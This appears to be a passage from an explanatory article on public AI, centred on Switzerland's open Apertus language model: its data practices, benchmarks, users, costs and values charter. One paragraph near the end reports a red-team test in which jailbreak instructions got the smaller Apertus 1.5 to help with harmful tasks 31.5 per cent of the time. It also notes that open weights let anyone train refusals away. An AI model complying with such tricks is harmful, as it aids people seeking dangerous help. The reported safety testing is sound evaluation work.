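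The European Commission has described plans for gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly 24 times as many as the Swiss team used at its peak. But a data centre that receives public money can still be used mostly for private work. Sieker and colleagues therefore want governments to guarantee computing time for fully open projects. Although they support public AI, they also complain that investors in computing often fail to say which public need it will meet.

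### Public data

Of the public AI projects, those that collect data most resemble the projects behind the older disputes over medical records. The Swiss team has published collections of training data from NASA, the Smithsonian museums and the national mapping agency. Few people would object to these, because satellite images and museum photographs do not reveal anyone's medical history. Sieker and colleagues want governments to build more such collections and to prevent companies from benefiting from them without giving anything back.

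An article in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security, argues that AI for public benefit needs public acceptance, permission from regulators and good data, and that data may matter most. But getting the data can depend on public acceptance. Objections from patients and doctors helped to stop care.data before it had collected any records from family doctors.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

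Apertus, Latin for "open", is the most thoroughly documented attempt by public institutions to build a large language model. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, lead it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Each version comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training).

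EPFL's *Apertus* puts the investment at more than 10 million GPU hours on the centre's supercomputer, Alps, plus funding from the ETH Board, which supervises the universities. GPUs are the chips used to train AI models. At an assumed commercial price of $3 an hour, the computing would be worth about $30 million, including research on other models.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the model's first version on 15 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English. They used only openly available sources and filtered out toxic text and personal information.

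The Apertus team also honoured websites' refusals to be copied retroactively. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists what automated programs may copy. The team applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to copies of the web made in earlier years. If a newspaper first blocked AI programs in 2024, the team excluded articles collected from its site in 2019. This is more than most developers do, but it is still an opt-out. The owner of a small website who has never heard of robots.txt counts as willing, and the people the website describes have no say.

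The team left some tokens out of the training loss so that the model was never trained to predict a whole passage word for word. This largely prevented it from reproducing its training texts verbatim, even those repeated 128 times in training.

Removing personal data after training is harder. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the project handles deletion requests by changing its data filters and releasing new versions at least twice a year. It urges users to download the latest version every six months but cannot force them to. A person's details may therefore be removed from the next version of Apertus while thousands of old copies stay in use.

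Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish the parameters of some models but not all the data behind them. The Swiss team publishes both, along with its code, its training methods and a charter of the values it wants the model to follow. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026), an outside assessment of the first version's training-data summary, gave the summary 87 per cent for transparency and 84 per cent for usefulness, but gave its section on general information only 48 per cent for clarity.

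### How good it is

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the larger Apertus model with others, including OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5, before the final training that turns a model into an assistant. OLMo 3 is also fully open, while Qwen3.5 comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes the model's parameters. Both are less than half the size of the larger Apertus model.

| Test, score in per cent | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3.5 |
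|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 36.0 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code, average of eight tests | 42.6 | 58.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Tests in many languages, average of six | 52.7 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Apertus improved greatly in ten months but remains far behind Qwen, except on multilingual tests. Public ownership is probably not the main reason for the gap, since all five fully open models of this class in the comparison scored below 50 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, regardless of who built them. Their developers share restrictions on data, but most also have much less money than Alibaba, Qwen's developer, and it is not possible to tell from the scores how much each factor contributes.

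The emphasis on languages has had some success. The larger Apertus model has an error rate of 31 per cent when transcribing Ukrainian speech. That is poor, but the two Alibaba audio models in the comparison have error rates of 58 and 99 per cent. Both Alibaba models do better than Apertus in English.

Liip, a Zurich web agency, tested Apertus in more ordinary conditions. It runs two versions of a chatbot that answers questions from the city's website, one using Apertus and the other using a cheap OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the agency's automatic scoring rated 59 per cent of the Apertus version's answers as good, compared with 87 per cent for Luna. In a separate test, both answered the same 20 questions. Luna did better on six, Apertus did better on two and they tied on 12.

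When asked who the mayor was, Apertus answered that the documents did not name one, while Luna gave the right name. But Liip had paired Apertus with a weaker search tool, which probably failed to find the right page, so the test compares whole systems more than models. Apertus also cost about four times as much per token as Luna, so Liip gave it half as much source text to limit the cost. Each question would still cost roughly twice as much if the source text accounts for most of the bill.

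### Who uses it

The Apertus models were downloaded more than four million times in their first year, but this is a weak measure of use because one developer can download a model many times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages the project's community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). That is about one for every 57,000 downloads. There are surely other deployments he has not heard of, but hardly enough to account for the difference.

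The canton of Ticino, the best-documented public user of Apertus, chose the model to translate administrative documents. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages and needs to keep them confidential. Because the canton runs the translation service itself, it does not have to send asylum seekers' files to a commercial provider. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

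These users need privacy or knowledge of a model's origins more than they need the most capable one. Others have held back, including Liip, which had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026 because it did not think the model was ready.

Singapore has taken a cheaper route. AI Singapore adapts existing models to the region's languages instead of always training its own from scratch, and has used Apertus as well as models from Meta and Alibaba. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that Apertus was valuable for research because its makers disclose exactly what data they used. This approach gives Singapore good models quickly, but it depends on foreign developers continuing to publish theirs.

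### Government services on company models

Officials who use AI at work mostly use models made by private companies. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, opened USAi, a platform where federal staff could try models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies control the models offered on this government-controlled platform. Control is similarly divided in England's Federated Data Platform, which runs on Palantir's software.

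This gives civil servants far better models than a public laboratory could build for them. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their assistants for $1. That price is a reason for caution, because an agency that has reorganised its work around one assistant will find it hard to refuse whatever the company charges next. USAi reduces the problem by offering several companies' models side by side, but it gives the public none of the rights that the Public AI Network asks for.

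### Against the private laboratories

Public AI budgets are tiny compared with private ones. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. That is about 30,000 times the estimated value of the Swiss computing time and about 40 times the EU's gigafactory fund. Anthropic will spend the money over years, and much of what it buys will serve paying customers, but no reasonable adjustment for these differences would bring the figures close.

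Whether the difference matters depends on the goal of public AI, and its supporters disagree about that goal. Sieker and colleagues want at least one fully open model that is nearly as capable as the best private systems. Apertus does not come near this. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino firm that otherwise likes the model, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's announcement that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

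Schlag's goal is more realistic, because a translation service for a migration office does not need a model that can prove theorems. But this goal also weakens the claim that public AI will be a counterweight to the large companies, because people who want the most capable assistant will still use the companies' products.

### The case for public AI

Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, argues that models under corporate control tend to reflect the interests of corporations and billionaires. He wants a public option to exist alongside corporate models, not replace them. Independence, access and accountability come up repeatedly in this literature as benefits of public AI.

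Apertus gives a government more independence in using a model than in building one. Once Ticino has a copy, no company can withdraw it, raise its price or suddenly change how it behaves. But the team still depends on others to make the next version, because it needs Nvidia's chips and has trained Apertus on examples of reasoning that stronger models wrote. A country could keep using its current model during a trade dispute, but it might struggle to build a successor.

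People need computing power as well as permission to download a model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that someone has to pay for the computers that run, adapt and supervise it. Few households could run a model with 70 billion parameters. Public AI, an organisation Tan helps lead, therefore offers Apertus through a website, and in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) it describes itself as the model's official international deployer. Ordinary users may see little point in this while companies also give away chatbots. The case for Apertus is much stronger for researchers, who can't study how training data shapes a company's model if the company keeps the data secret.

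Published data and values also make it easier to hold developers to account. Anyone can compare Apertus's outputs with its charter and check which websites are in its training data. But people also need a way to act on what they find. Australians could work out what was wrong with Robodebt's averaging long before the government stopped it. Similarly, publishing the charter doesn't give a Swiss citizen the power to change a line she dislikes.

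### Cost, speed and waste

The Financial Times opinion article *Should the public sector build its own AI?* considers an economic objection to public AI. Governments usually build infrastructure that markets fail to provide, but companies already provide AI in abundance, so governments could regulate it instead, as they do with electricity. The article answers that AI has too many uses for that kind of regulation. A regulator can forbid a harmful use, but it would struggle to make a company build a model that respects a particular culture. This is a decent argument for small models in neglected languages, but it does not justify a public copy of a general assistant that companies already sell cheaply.

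In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works in the AI infrastructure business, complains that most papers on the subject take the government's point of view and contain ideas that are six months out of date. His work gives him a stake in the matter, but public AI does move slowly. Apertus took ten months to go from its first version to 1.5, and its published plan puts version 2.0 in 2027, while companies release new models every few months.

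*Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), replies that Apertus should not be judged by comparison with ChatGPT. The project lets students work on a modern model, which few can do anywhere else, and gives companies a base to adapt. Training students is a real benefit even if nobody uses the model. But it is also a convenient defence, because any project that teaches people would then count as a success.

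Apertus also takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power, which climate scientists and others could use. Lavrovsky concedes that people dispute how the initiative allocates it. A fair test of waste would compare Apertus with the next best use of those 10 million hours, but nobody has published such a comparison. Small models address part of the criticism. The Apertus team has made 16 compact versions that run on modest hardware. For jobs like translation, these may give the public more for its money than another attempt at a large model.

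### Values and surveillance

A Financial Times article argues that governments should be able to shape a model's values, a power that critics fear. It describes a chatbot from Humain, a Saudi-backed company, that is trained to respect Middle Eastern cultural norms. A supporter would call this cultural independence, but a Saudi dissident might reasonably call it censorship.

Apertus addresses the fear better than most models because its charter is public and anyone who objects can retrain a copy. A future government could rewrite the charter, but people could see the change. In version 1.5, only the smaller model went through a final stage of training on the charter.

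Politicians can also influence privately owned AI when the government is a large customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The public may learn less about the result of such influence than it would from a published charter.

Surveillance is a smaller danger when people run a model themselves. When Bajour's journalists use Apertus in their own office, the Swiss state does not see what they ask, although the official download records each user's email address and username. A chatbot on a government server would be riskier, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages.

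Developers have reason to want those conversations, since companies improve their products by studying how people use them. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Apertus researchers agreed to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss firm Proton. This is a sensible compromise, although people who volunteer feedback may not be typical of Lumo's users.

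Openness carries a risk, because anyone with a copy of a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Xu and colleagues tried instructions that people had written to trick the smaller Apertus 1.5 into helping with harmful tasks, and 31.5 per cent succeeded. Before release they also test versions with the refusals removed, and a single severe risk can block publication. This procedure is responsible, but they say the main protection against misuse is the model's limited ability. That protection will weaken as the models improve, so Sieker and colleagues' goal of an open model close to the best private ones would make the safety problem much harder than Apertus's more modest goal does.

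### Public data centres and government stakes

In the United States, the argument has moved towards who should own the computers and the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that governments could sensibly build and own AI data centres, as long as they also received the profits. The Department of Energy had taken a different approach that July, when it chose four of its own sites for data centres that companies would build and run. Public ownership of the land gives researchers no additional right to use the computers.

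The government has also become a shareholder in Intel, the chip maker. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already promised. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and others, and could pay the returns to citizens.

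Supporters of such stakes argue that taxpayers who carry part of the risk should share the profits. This is a fair argument, particularly when the alternative is a grant with nothing in return. But a government that regulates a company it partly owns has a reason to go easy on it, because a strict rule could lower the value of its shares. Sitaraman and Parek describe much closer ties between state and company in China, where the government can directly steer AI development.

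A minority stake in AI companies gives the public income but not access, openness or much control. A wealth fund could own a tenth of every AI company and still not know what data their models were trained on. Such a fund would not count as public AI under the Bertelsmann definition, though it might raise household incomes more than any project that meets the definition.

### How people have reacted

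Public AI has so far met little organised resistance and not much enthusiasm. Some early users of Apertus called it "unusable", but Ibrahim's account of its first year mentions no protest or lawsuit. Many people have probably never come across it. From January to June 2026 the Apertus version of Liip's Zurich chatbot answered 1,466 questions, or about eight a day, in a city of more than 400,000 people. The version with an OpenAI model answered nearly three times as many.

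Few people have had a reason to object to Apertus, so it is not yet evidence that people accept public AI. A translation tool in a cantonal office does not test public acceptance the way billing people or collecting their medical records does.

Data centres provoke much stronger reactions because neighbours notice them. Many American communities have fought private ones over electricity, water and noise, and in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction nationwide until Congress passed safeguards. Public projects face these objections too. The University of Michigan, a public university, planned a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. During 2025 residents and township officials opposed the site, and some objected to the weapons research as well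 as the power and water use.
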